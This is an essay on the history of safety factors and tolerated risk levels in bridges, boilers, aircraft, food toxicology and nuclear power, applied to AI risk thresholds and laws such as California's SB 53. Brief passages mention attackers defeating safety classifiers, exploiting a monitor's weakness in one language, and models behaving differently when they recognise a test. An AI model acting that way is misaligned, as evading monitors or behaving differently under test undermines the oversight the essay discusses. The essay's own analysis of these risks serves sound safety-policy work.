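In 1849, two years after the River Dee railway bridge disaster, a British Royal Commission asked leading engineers how large the safety factor for bridges should be. According to a lecture transcribed in *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*, one said three, another said seven, and the commission chose six. Engineers could measure a girder's strength by loading it until it broke, but the factor of six was a judgment within the range of expert opinion.

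Engineers could also test a finished bridge. Taylor (2013), in *Iron, Engineering and Architectural History in Crisis*, describes public demonstrations before some iron bridges opened, including Isambard Kingdom Brunel's railway bridge at Chepstow in 1852. Such a test showed that the bridge could carry the test load that day, but not how much more it could have carried.

Engineers varied the factor with the material and the type of load. An old construction textbook, in its chapter *Safe Or Working Stresses For Cast Iron Wrought Iron And Steel*, recommends 3 for wrought-iron girders under a steady load and 6 under a moving one. It credits the 3 to "S." and "R.", the second presumably William Rankine, the Scottish engineer and textbook writer. For cast-iron pillars exposed to sideways shocks, the recommended factor is 10. The *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook* has an even wider range:

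| Material | Steady load (buildings) | Variable load (bridges) | Machinery | Machinery in hard use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrought iron | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Steel | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Cast iron | 6 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Wood | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Brickwork | 15 | 25 | 30 | 40 |

Some of this pattern had a basis in mechanics. A load applied suddenly can stretch an elastic bar twice as far as the same load applied slowly. In 1869 the engineer William Unwin described a rule that made the factor for moving loads double the factor for steady ones. YourDictionary's *factor of safety* includes a quotation calling the rule rational "so far as knowledge went at that time". Later, the German engineer Bach used scattered test results to set the allowable stresses for constant, increasing and alternating loads in a ratio of 3:2:1. These ratios don't determine the factor for steady loads, and Baumann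 says only that a factor of 4 to 5 "became customary" for them.

Masonry arches show most clearly why people spoke of ignorance. Engineers could not tell exactly where the forces ran through an arch, so they added material to cover what the 11th edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica calls "contingencies not calculable". Some builders later put hinges in their arches, which fixed the path of the forces. This let them calculate the stresses with less uncertainty and save a considerable amount of material.

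Many nineteenth-century bridges failed despite large safety factors. A USENIX conference slide, *Learning from other fields*, says that a quarter of iron truss railway bridges failed in the 1800s. It adds that engineers have since learned to study failures and build in redundancy, as well as keep a margin of 3 to 6 times the calculated load.

### The American boiler code: 5, 4 and 3.5

A boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. That and other disasters led the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) to publish its first boiler code in 1914. The code limits the stress in a boiler's steel to a fraction of the steel's tensile strength, the stress at which it breaks when pulled.

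| Period | Factor on tensile strength | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Second World War | 5 | |
| During the war | 4 | To save steel |
| Late 1940s | 5 | Return to the pre-war level |
| From 1950 or 1951 | 4 | None given in these accounts |
| From 1999 | 3.5 | Better technology, a good safety record and foreign competition |

*ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Evaluation and Equivalence Study* (Oland, Lower and Rose, 2017) reprints the main history, a passage from a 1998 book by Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder. The passage omits the safety factor's return to 5, which two contributors to an engineers' forum supply. In *1949 Code Allowables*, jharris3 noticed that ASME allowed a stress of 13,750 pounds per square inch for one grade of steel in 1943, 11,000 in 1949 and 13,750 again in 1952. Since 4 × 13,750 and 5 × 11,000 both equal 55,000, only the factor had changed,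 not the assumed strength of the steel. In *1946 ASME Sect 8*, MIMFFS says the factor changed permanently to 4 in 1951, while a reply to jharris3 puts the change in the 1950 edition.

A shortage therefore prompted the first reduction, without new evidence that a factor of 4 was safe. The boilers and pressure vessels built to the lower factor later provided some evidence.

Later reductions had better technical support. In the 1960s an ASME committee looked for ways to allow higher stresses without reducing safety. ASME (1969) explained that engineers could now calculate the stresses at individual points of a vessel, which allowed them to replace "a larger factor which really reflected lack of knowledge". Designers could use the higher stresses if they did this detailed analysis instead of following the simple rules, which required thicker walls. For the same reason, ASME could use a smaller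 factor for nuclear components (3) than for heating boilers (5), which get much less quality control.

In 1996 ASME's committees asked an associated research council whether they could safely lower the factor of 4. The council reviewed the improvements made since the early 1940s. The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) lists better steel, welding and inspection among them. The council's report was favorable, and ASME adopted 3.5. Bernstein and Yoder also mention a commercial motive, which was that American manufacturers had to use more steel than their competitors because most other countries did not limit stress by tensile strength in this way.

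Lowering the safety factor from 4 to 3.5 raises the allowed stress by 14%, but the increase is often smaller because ASME also limits stress to two-thirds of the yield strength, the stress at which steel bends permanently. For a steel that yields at 30,000 pounds per square inch and breaks at 75,000, the old factor allowed 18,750. The new factor alone would allow 21,429, but the yield limit caps the stress at 20,000, an increase of about 7%.

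ASME also sometimes tightened its limits, significantly lowering the allowed stresses at high temperatures in response to new laboratory data. The lower safety factor allowed higher stresses, but the Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board reaffirmed in 2007 that owners of existing vessels could not use them. This restriction makes sense because changing the factor does not improve the welds in an older vessel.

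### The 1.5 factor for aircraft

Wilbur Wright wrote to his father in 1900 that he was building his machine to carry about five times his weight. Later designers needed a smaller safety factor, because a heavier structure makes an aircraft perform worse. American aircraft have used a factor of 1.5 since the 1930s, which means the structure must not break at 1.5 times the limit load, roughly the highest load expected in service.

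In *Factor of Safety*, Muller and Schmid (1978) trace this number through the recollections of two engineers who helped write the rules. In the 1920s the US Army specified only the load at which an aircraft might fail, measured in multiples of its weight, or g. Engineers generally assumed this was twice the highest load in service. Then pilots began to carry instruments that measured the load in flight. In 1924 James Doolittle reached 7.8 g in a fighter designed for 8.5 g, a factor of 1.09. The Army raised the design load for fighters to 12 g, but in tests reported in 1930 a PW-9 fighter reached 9 g, a factor of 1.33.

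Two groups of researchers used the PW-9 flight tests to judge the rules for tail strength. Both found that the measured loads were about two-thirds of the design loads, but they assumed different safety factors. One group assumed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. The other assumed 1.5 and concluded that they were about right.

The Army adopted a safety factor of 1.5 for tails in 1930 and for the whole aircraft in March 1934, and civil regulators adopted it the same year. Modlin and Zipay (2014) note in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* that nobody could support the factor statistically at the time.

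A popular explanation is that 1.5 came from aluminium. The alloy 24ST breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it bends permanently, so a part that just withstands 1.5 times the limit load will not bend at the limit load itself. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, reject this explanation and give the ratios for materials of the period:

| Material | Breaking strength divided by yield strength |
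|---|---|
| 17ST aluminium sheet | 1.72 |
| 24ST aluminium sheet | 1.55 |
| 1025 steel | 1.53 |
| Spruce, in bending | 1.52 |
| X-4130 steel | 1.27 to 1.29 |

The table is weaker evidence than they suggest, because three of the five ratios are close to 1.5. The order of events is more convincing. The Army already used 1.5 for tails when 24ST was coming into use, and the aluminium then in service, 17ST, would have implied a factor of 1.7. A. Epstein, who wrote the Army's 1936 structural specification, recalled that the number began as "an opinion of what was representative" of flying in service. Aircraft were regularly reaching two-thirds of their design loads without damage. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, favored 1.5 partly because it let existing aircraft keep flying as they already did.

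In 1939 this misunderstanding led the Army's head of structures to consider lowering the factor, because newer alloys had smaller ratios. He dropped the idea after hearing that the factor also covered metal fatigue, errors in stress analysis, variations in metal thickness, and perhaps enemy shellfire.

The safety factor has stayed the same for 90 years, but engineers have changed their minds about what it is for. Zipay and colleagues say it covers unexpectedly high loads, the extra bending they cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. They insist that it does not cover errors in analysis.

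A comparison with Germany shows how little the number means without the load that goes with it. Ebner (1957), in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*, calculated the breaking load that each country required for very heavy aircraft:

- United States: 1.5 × 2.5 g = 3.75 g
- Germany: 1.8 × 2.0 g = 3.6 g

The American aircraft had the smaller safety factor but had to be slightly stronger. Ebner called both the factors and the loads empirical quantities with "hardly any physical significance".

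Later engineers copied such numbers without their original conditions. A study for the booster of the X-20, a planned American spaceplane, proposed a factor of 1.4 against breaking and 1.1 against permanent bending. NASA widely adopted the 1.4 but accepted 1.0 for bending. Zipay and colleagues also describe how some programmes allowed a factor of 2.0 for particular untested parts, and how its use spread until engineers treated it as a general excuse not to test.

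The factor of 1.5 has lasted partly because lowering it would save little weight. Zipay and colleagues estimate that a factor of 1.4 would reduce an aircraft's structural weight by 4%, and 1.25 by about 10%. Another reason is that aircraft do meet loads above the limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell some 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and landed safely after forces of up to 5 g. Muller and Schmid add that engineers were reluctant to make any change that might undermine confidence in new designs. They also found that the military accepted a lower factor for missiles, 1.25, published in 1959, though Dayton Aerospace notes that 1.5 still applied to launching, transport and handling. The current American military guide calls 1.5 a "factor of uncertainty".

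### The 100-fold factor for food additives

Toxicologists divide a dose that appears harmless in animals by a safety factor to set the dose that people may eat every day. If the highest dose without visible harm in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, a factor of 100 gives an acceptable human dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram per day, or 35 milligrams a day for a person who weighs 70 kilograms.

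Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration set out the "100-fold margin of safety" in 1954. According to *The origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk*, their approach relied on the common view that most chemicals do harm only above a threshold dose. The harmless dose came from animal experiments, but the factor of 100 was a round number.

Toxicologists later explained the factor of 100 as 10 × 10, with one ten in case people are more sensitive than the test animals and the other because some people are more sensitive than average. This turned one convention into two claims that researchers could test. For example, *Regulatory history and experimental support of uncertainty (safety) factors* cites comparisons of the toxic doses of cancer drugs in animals and people. Cancer drugs are unusually useful for this comparison because doctors give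 patients doses close to toxic.

In the 1990s toxicologists split each factor of ten into two parts. One covers how much of a substance reaches the sensitive organ, and the other covers how strongly the organ reacts. The usual values are 4 × 2.5 for the difference between species and about 3.2 × 3.2 for the differences between people. A regulator with good data can replace one part and keep the others. If people and rats clear an additive from the body equally fast, the 4 becomes 1 and the total factor falls from 100 to 25. If people clear it eight times more slowly, the 4 becomes 8 and the total rises to 200.

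Dividing a dose by 100 gives a safe dose only if there is a threshold below which the substance does no harm. Before about 1960, toxicologists treated cancer like other kinds of harm, but they later began to assume that even a small dose of a carcinogen might carry a small risk. Under that assumption, dividing by 100 reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, so someone has to decide how small a risk is acceptable.

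### Probabilities instead of factors

According to *A history of the safety factors* (2011), critics of safety factors find it odd that engineers calculate stresses to a hundredth of a percent and then add a margin of 50% to 100%. The alternative is probabilistic design, in which engineers estimate how loads and strengths vary and design for an acceptably small chance of failure. German researchers proposed this for aircraft in 1932, partly because pilots have little control over gusts, and engineers can describe the size and frequency of gusts only with statistics.

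Zipay and colleagues give a simple version of the calculation, which assumes that loads follow a bell curve centered on zero, the limit load is three standard deviations from zero, and every aircraft breaks at exactly the limit load times the safety factor.

| Safety factor | Breaking load in standard deviations | Chance that a load exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1 in 290,000 |
| 1.4 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
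| 1.25 | 3.75 | 1 in 11,000 |

This tells a designer more than the factor does, because it shows how much the last 0.1 of the factor changes the risk. But it is sensitive to errors in placing the limit load. If the limit load is actually 2.5 standard deviations from the mean instead of 3, an aircraft with a factor of 1.5 breaks at 3.75 standard deviations and has the same risk as in the last row. Engineers rarely have enough data on extreme loads to rule out an error of that size.

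Other objections concern what the calculation leaves out. Thorburn and MacArthur argue that the greatest danger to the public is a gross error in design or construction, which fine adjustments to the margins do not address. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so nobody learns how much reserve strength they had. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* finds that two probabilistic codes that are about equally justifiable can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. A probability can therefore depend on convention as much as a safety factor does, though fewer people will notice.

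Most modern building codes combine the two methods by using separate factors for separate uncertainties. Suppose a floor weighs 10 tonnes and has to hold a 10-tonne crowd. A single factor of 1.5 requires a strength of 30 tonnes. Factors of 1.2 for the floor, whose weight engineers know well, and 1.6 for the crowd require 28 tonnes. If the floor weighs 2 tonnes and the crowd 18, the single factor still requires 30 tonnes, but the separate factors require 31.2. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, describe a similar approach for aerospace, with factors calibrated on data about loads and strengths.

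Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. In most applications, though, too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure, and engineers need safety factors for dangers to which they can't assign a meaningful probability. Their conclusion is reasonable for structures. Probabilities are even harder to estimate for AI, but that alone doesn't justify using safety factors there, because a safety factor also requires a known breaking load.

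### What carries over to AI

The question on the USENIX slide is what the equivalent of a safety margin would be in computing. An AI cutoff is usually not a safety margin. Dividing Anthropic's 50% cutoff on hard software problems by Claude Opus 4's score of 39.5% gives 1.27, but this is not a safety factor, because nobody has shown that anything fails at 50%. A model that scores 40% is also not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 20%, in the way that a load of twenty tonnes is twice as heavy as one of ten.

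Testing safeguards is the closest AI developers can come to testing a specimen until it breaks. The few people who fully defeated Anthropic's earlier classifiers needed 50 hours on average. If a typical attacker gave up after five, the developer could claim a safety factor of ten, measured in hours of effort. A steel beam doesn't get weaker when someone breaks another like it, but the first person to defeat a safeguard may publish the method, and the next attacker then needs only minutes.

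Testing a dangerous capability to the point of failure would mean letting someone use it. Toxicologists have the same problem because they cannot poison people to find the limit, and their solution is the most useful one for AI. They found substances with data from both animals and people, and checked how well the animal data predicted the human data. A developer could compare a model's effect on written plans with its effect on laboratory work in the same way. Anthropic's written trial of Opus 4 and the later laboratory trial with novices make one loosely matched pair. That pair cannot support a factor for converting written results into laboratory results, but 20 well-matched pairs might.

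Learning from failures in service is harder with AI. Boilers exploded often enough for engineers to study the causes, but a catastrophe caused by AI would be rare even if the risk were unacceptable. If 20 releases pass without one, the chance of catastrophe could still be as high as 14% per release, at the usual 95% confidence. The flight measurements of the 1920s are a better model. Doolittle's reading of 7.8 g showed the Army, without a crash, that its assumed factor was wrong. For AI, the equivalent would be records of near misses, such as successful attacks on a monitor or dangerous answers that reached a user. Developers would count too few of them, because a monitor misses some misuse, whereas an accelerometer records every overload.

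In principle, developers can also adjust a limit step by step, as ASME did. Anthropic's comparison of successive classifiers on attacks and real traffic is a good example of the evidence needed. Its changes to capability thresholds are less like ASME's. When ASME lowered its safety factor from 4 to 3.5, it could cite improvements in steel and welding since the 1940s. Anthropic published no comparable reason when it raised the threshold in its DNA screening test from one pathogen to ten. It had also reused its fivefold uplift threshold outside the kind of trial it was meant for, much as NASA kept the 1.4 without the 1.1.

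AI systems also change faster. Engineers took more than half a century to lower the safety factor from 5 to 3.5, and steam pressure did not change in that time. AI developers replace their models within months, and people find new uses for the old ones. Aircraft engineers had a milder form of this problem with the American B-47 bomber. According to AFGROW, its weight grew from 125,000 to 206,700 pounds across production models and crews began to fly a new bombing manoeuvre, so the loads no longer matched the design. The Air Force's programme for monitoring the structural condition of its aircraft began with the B-47. A language model's performance can change as much without any new training. For example, experimental software around Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled its best speedup on one task.

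Developers could use such surprises to choose a margin. In *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models*, Alexander Shlyakhter of Harvard proposed deriving safety factors from past errors in physical measurements and in energy and population forecasts. For AI, developers would record how much scores rose when someone later found a better way to use the same model. Claude Opus 4.6's speedup rose by a factor of 2.2, so a margin of 1.5 would have been too small.

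Such a record would be much less useful against someone looking for weaknesses. Engineers can reasonably treat gusts as random because gusts don't depend on an aircraft's weak points. But an attacker who finds that a monitor works poorly in one language will use that language every time, so the average detection rate then means little. Unlike a steel specimen, a model can also behave differently if it recognizes a test.

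## How much harm, and how likely: AI law beside aviation and nuclear power

A risk threshold combines an amount of harm with a probability. AI laws and company policies usually state the amount and leave out the probability. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but doesn't say how likely that has to be before a developer must take it seriously. Aviation, nuclear and workplace regulators have published probabilities, some based on accident records and others close to guesses.

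### Fifty people or a billion dollars

| Text | People | Damage | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", no number | $500 million | "Unreasonable risk" |
| xAI's draft, February 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and non-trivial risk" |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |
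| California SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" |

None of them states a tolerated probability.

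The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts only harm from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A thousand separate incidents that each killed ten people would therefore not count as a catastrophe under the law. The figures in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* served a narrower purpose, which was to describe the requests for which its model Grok should apply stronger safeguards.

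The state laws set a much lower threshold for damage than OpenAI's definition does. The White House estimated that NotPetya, destructive malware released in 2017, cost about $10 billion. That is ten times California's figure and a small fraction of OpenAI's, though lost business may not count as property damage under California's law. Anthropic's policy uses roughly the same scale as OpenAI's, but Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, an article for the conservative magazine The New American, that a bill from Anthropic uses California's figures.

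The state figures also have less force than they appear to. They determine which risks a large developer must cover in its published framework and which incidents it must report, but crossing them doesn't stop a release. New York's original law banned the deployment of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, legislators removed that ban in the March amendments, which take effect in January 2027.

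### Why 50?

An earlier analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly defined catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, but by September 2025 the figure was 50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators had made to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't include the lower casualty figure, which has the opposite effect because it brings more possible events under the law.

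Adam Billen, who spoke for the bill at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, said the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. The new number may have come from those talks or from an earlier round of amendments.

The committee does explain its choice of harms. An expert group convened by the governor had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already allow. In the committee's view, each kind of harm in the definition used to require expert knowledge. That is a reason to include weapons and cyberattacks, but not to set the threshold at 50 people rather than 100 or 500. The committee's summary describes the figure as "more than 50 deaths", although the law also counts serious injuries.

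New York uses 50 because its legislators replaced their own definition with California's. Cooley describes the new definition as copied, and the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word. Companies benefit from having one definition to follow, but the agreement between the two states is not independent evidence that 50 is the right number.

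The two halves of the definition can be checked against each other by dividing the dollar amount by the number of people. A billion dollars comes to $20 million per person for 50 people and $10 million for 100. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules, so either number of people is in a sensible range. OpenAI's definition works out to roughly $100 million per person. Nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that legislators did this calculation, and 50 and a billion look like round numbers.

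The lack of a stated probability matters more than whether the threshold is 50 people or 100. Suppose that each year one model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in a million chance of causing one that kills 6,000. The first would kill six people a year on average and the second 0.006. Both incidents would be catastrophes under California's definition, so the law distinguishes the two models only by whether the risk is "material". A developer could reasonably read that word as 1 in 100 or as 1 in 100,000.

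### One in a billion flight hours

American aviation law also once set its limit on risk only in words. It says that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". Regulators put a number on that phrase in their guidance, and Koessler and colleagues give the number as one in a billion per flight hour.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the derivation in its own guidance, AMC 25.1309:

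1. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Aircraft systems, such as flight controls and electrical power, accounted for about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. New designs should do no worse.
3. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share.

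In numbers:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults produces it.

The first two steps come from experience, plus a judgment that the existing accident rate was good enough to serve as a ceiling. The guidance itself calls the 100 arbitrary. If an aircraft has 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total is three per ten million hours, three times the target. With 30 conditions at the limit, the total is less than a third of the target. The real total also depends on how far below the limit most conditions are.

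The assumption gave each system a fixed share of the overall target, so the team working on the brakes, for example, could check its own part. Without it, nobody could tell whether a new aircraft met the target until engineers had analysed every system together. An equal split is crude, since some systems are much harder to make reliable than others, but it is simple to apply.

Aviation regulators also set lower probability limits for more harmful failures. The limit is one in ten million per hour for failures that could seriously or fatally injure a few people, and one in 100,000 per hour for those that would significantly reduce safety margins. The AI laws define only one level of harm.

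### A thousandth of existing risk

In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead set limits relative to the risks that people living near a reactor already faced. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of accidental death from all other causes, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their fatal cancer risk from all other causes.

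Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer about 2 in 1,000. The goals therefore come to:

- prompt death: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 2 million a year
- cancer: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 500,000 a year

The commission chose 0.1% because so small an added risk should give people living near a plant no special concern. It also said that a risk somewhat above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. So the fraction was a judgment about what people would find reassuring, and 0.2% or 0.05% would have fitted the same reasoning.

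A goal in this form also changes when the other risks change, even for reasons unrelated to reactors. By 2022, accidental deaths in the United States had risen to about 7 in 10,000 a year, largely because of drug overdoses. Recalculating the goal with that rate would allow reactors to be 40% more dangerous.

The goals are hard to apply directly to a plant because the calculation has to follow radiation from the reactor to the people around it. The commission's staff often use a simpler target, which is that serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Like a capability test, this target is a proxy, but it has the advantage that engineers understand most of the steps between a damaged core and a death.

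### Britain's limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its limits in 1988, after a long public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, Sizewell B. It revised the document in 1992 and later extended the approach to other industries. The limits apply to a person's risk of death per year:

| Risk per year | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Intolerable for workers, except in unusual jobs |
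| Above 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable for members of the public |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |

When a risk falls between the upper limits and one in a million, a company must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule is called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers was based on experience and was roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary occupations. The limit for the public is a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000. The Executive argued that the public's limit should be lower because the public has the risk imposed on it, while workers are paid and have some choice. This argument supports a lower limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be exactly ten times lower. Most people exposed to an AI catastrophe would, like the public, have the risk imposed on them.

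The Executive also proposed in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an accident at one site that kills 50 people or more should be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on a study of the oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island, near London, whose risks the authorities had accepted after improvements.

The number of people is almost the same as California's, apparently by coincidence, but the British figure comes with a probability. If California applied that probability to each developer, a "material" risk would be one above 1 in 5,000 a year. Ten developers at that limit would together have about a 1 in 500 chance of causing such a disaster each year, or 2% over a decade. It is unclear whether Californians would accept that, since Canvey's risk fell mainly on people near one industrial site and a model's risk could fall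 on anyone.

### One in a million

The best-known tolerated risk is a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime, which American regulators have used for food, water and polluted land. Kathryn Kelly traced its history in a 1991 conference paper, *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, and found no scientific derivation for the number.

According to Kelly, the idea goes back to Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute. In 1961 they needed a definition of "virtual safety" for a statistical method of interpreting animal tests, and they used a risk of 1 in 100 million. Mantel told Kelly that they had pulled the number out of a hat. The Food and Drug Administration proposed the same figure in 1973 for residues of animal drugs in meat. In 1977 it settled on 1 in a million because it had decided that the stricter figure would restrict too much for little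 public health benefit.

The agency meant one in a million as a risk it could treat as essentially zero. Other regulators then adopted the number, and it came to look like a general boundary between safe and unsafe. But a higher risk, such as one in 100,000, may also be acceptable if avoiding it is very expensive. The US Environmental Protection Agency allows for this by using a range from one in 10,000 to one in a million when it cleans up polluted sites.

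### Which targets could experience check?

Regulators can check Britain's limit for workers directly, because a group of 100,000 people at the 1 in 1,000 limit would have about 100 deaths a year, too many to miss. The average across British workplaces is now about 1 in 250,000, so the limit matters only in the most dangerous jobs. It is also less strict than it sounds, because someone who worked at the limit for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying on the job.

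There is much less data for nuclear power. American commercial reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one serious core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979. That rate of 1 in 5,000 is twice the target of 1 in 10,000, but a single event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900. Worldwide, five reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That rate of 1 in 4,000 is clearly worse than the target, although the reactors had different designs and regulators, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima.

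Aviation has good data on its overall target, and fatal accidents on large jets have fallen to well below one per million flights. It has almost no data on its best-known number, the requirement that a single failure condition occur less than once in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, an aircraft type would have to fly about three billion hours without the failure, which would take 300 years for a fleet that flew ten million hours a year.

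Engineers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If a system fails only when two components fail in the same hour, with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the probability that the system fails is 1 in a billion, provided the two failures are independent. If failure of the second component also causes the first to fail in 1 of every 1,000 cases, perhaps because they share a power supply, the probability is about 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit.

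A numerical limit also depends on a prior judgment about how severe a failure would be, and Boeing got that judgment wrong for the 737 MAX. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people within two years of the aircraft's entry into service, after faulty readings from one sensor led a new flight-control function to push the nose down. Boeing had not classed an unintended activation of that function as catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to respond quickly, so the one in a billion limit never applied to it. AI developers make a similar judgment when they decide whether to treat a capability as a catastrophic risk.

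Nobody can check the cancer target against experience. If every American took on an extra lifetime risk of one in a million, that would add about five cancer cases a year to the roughly two million that already occur.

A tolerated rate of AI catastrophes would most resemble the nuclear case, but would rest on even less data. Suppose a government accepted the British figure of 1 in 5,000 a year for all AI developers together and divided it equally among ten. Each would get 1 in 50,000, and the ten would be as much an assumption as aviation's 100. A developer could not demonstrate such a low rate by operating safely for a few years. It would have to calculate the rate from a risk model, and AI has no inputs for one that are as well understood as the failure rate of a pump.

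### Proposals for AI

Few people have suggested actual numbers for AI. Campos and colleagues used 10% a year for damage to critical infrastructure as an illustration. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the chance of criminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but they don't suggest values for X and Y. They also mention a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon, but only to make the point that every release involves accepting some risk.

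In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a highly capable AI system before they build it. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in a 1959 article, the main source for the story, that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. This is a complete risk threshold, with a harm, a probability and an action, but it is arbitrary, and a handful of people would have applied it on behalf of everyone else.

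Fixing a risk tolerance in advance, like fixing a test cutoff, makes a bad result harder to excuse. But Koessler and colleagues warn that it also gives a company a reason to produce a low risk estimate, so the body that sets the tolerance should not leave the estimate to the company alone.

### What experts said

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest survey on the subject, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, mostly from an expert network run by the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, and 166 took part. The respondents were spread fairly evenly across academia, government, business and civil society, but 61% of those who gave a location were in the United States, Britain or France. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

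| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| AI companies may downplay risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Thresholds should have a justification | 1.42 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
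| Crossing a risk threshold should automatically block deployment | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents gave lukewarm support to the statement that thresholds should be quantitative, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest such share for any statement. They cared much more that thresholds be verifiable, which is a little odd, because a threshold defined by a word such as "material" is hard for an outsider to verify.

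They were also ambivalent about borrowing thresholds from other industries. They mildly supported basing AI risk thresholds on those of other safety-critical industries (0.61), about as much as on expert opinion (0.63) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59), but agreed slightly more strongly that such thresholds might not apply to AI (0.82). The two views are compatible if only the structure carries over. The respondents favoured the structure of the British system without its numbers: a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and the ALARP rule in between (0.90).

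Business respondents were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08, against 0.70 for everyone else) and less keen on notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These differences deserve caution because the samples seem to be small. The published averages are all multiples of 1/12 for business respondents and 1/33 for everyone else, which suggests groups of about 12 and 33 people. The paper's totals are also inconsistent. It counts 116 people who finished the survey and 55 who did not, which makes 171, but reports a total of 166.

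Schuett and colleagues warn that their survey questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They also did not ask respondents how much risk should be tolerated. One of the 45 participants in an accompanying public consultation objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

### Who may set the figure

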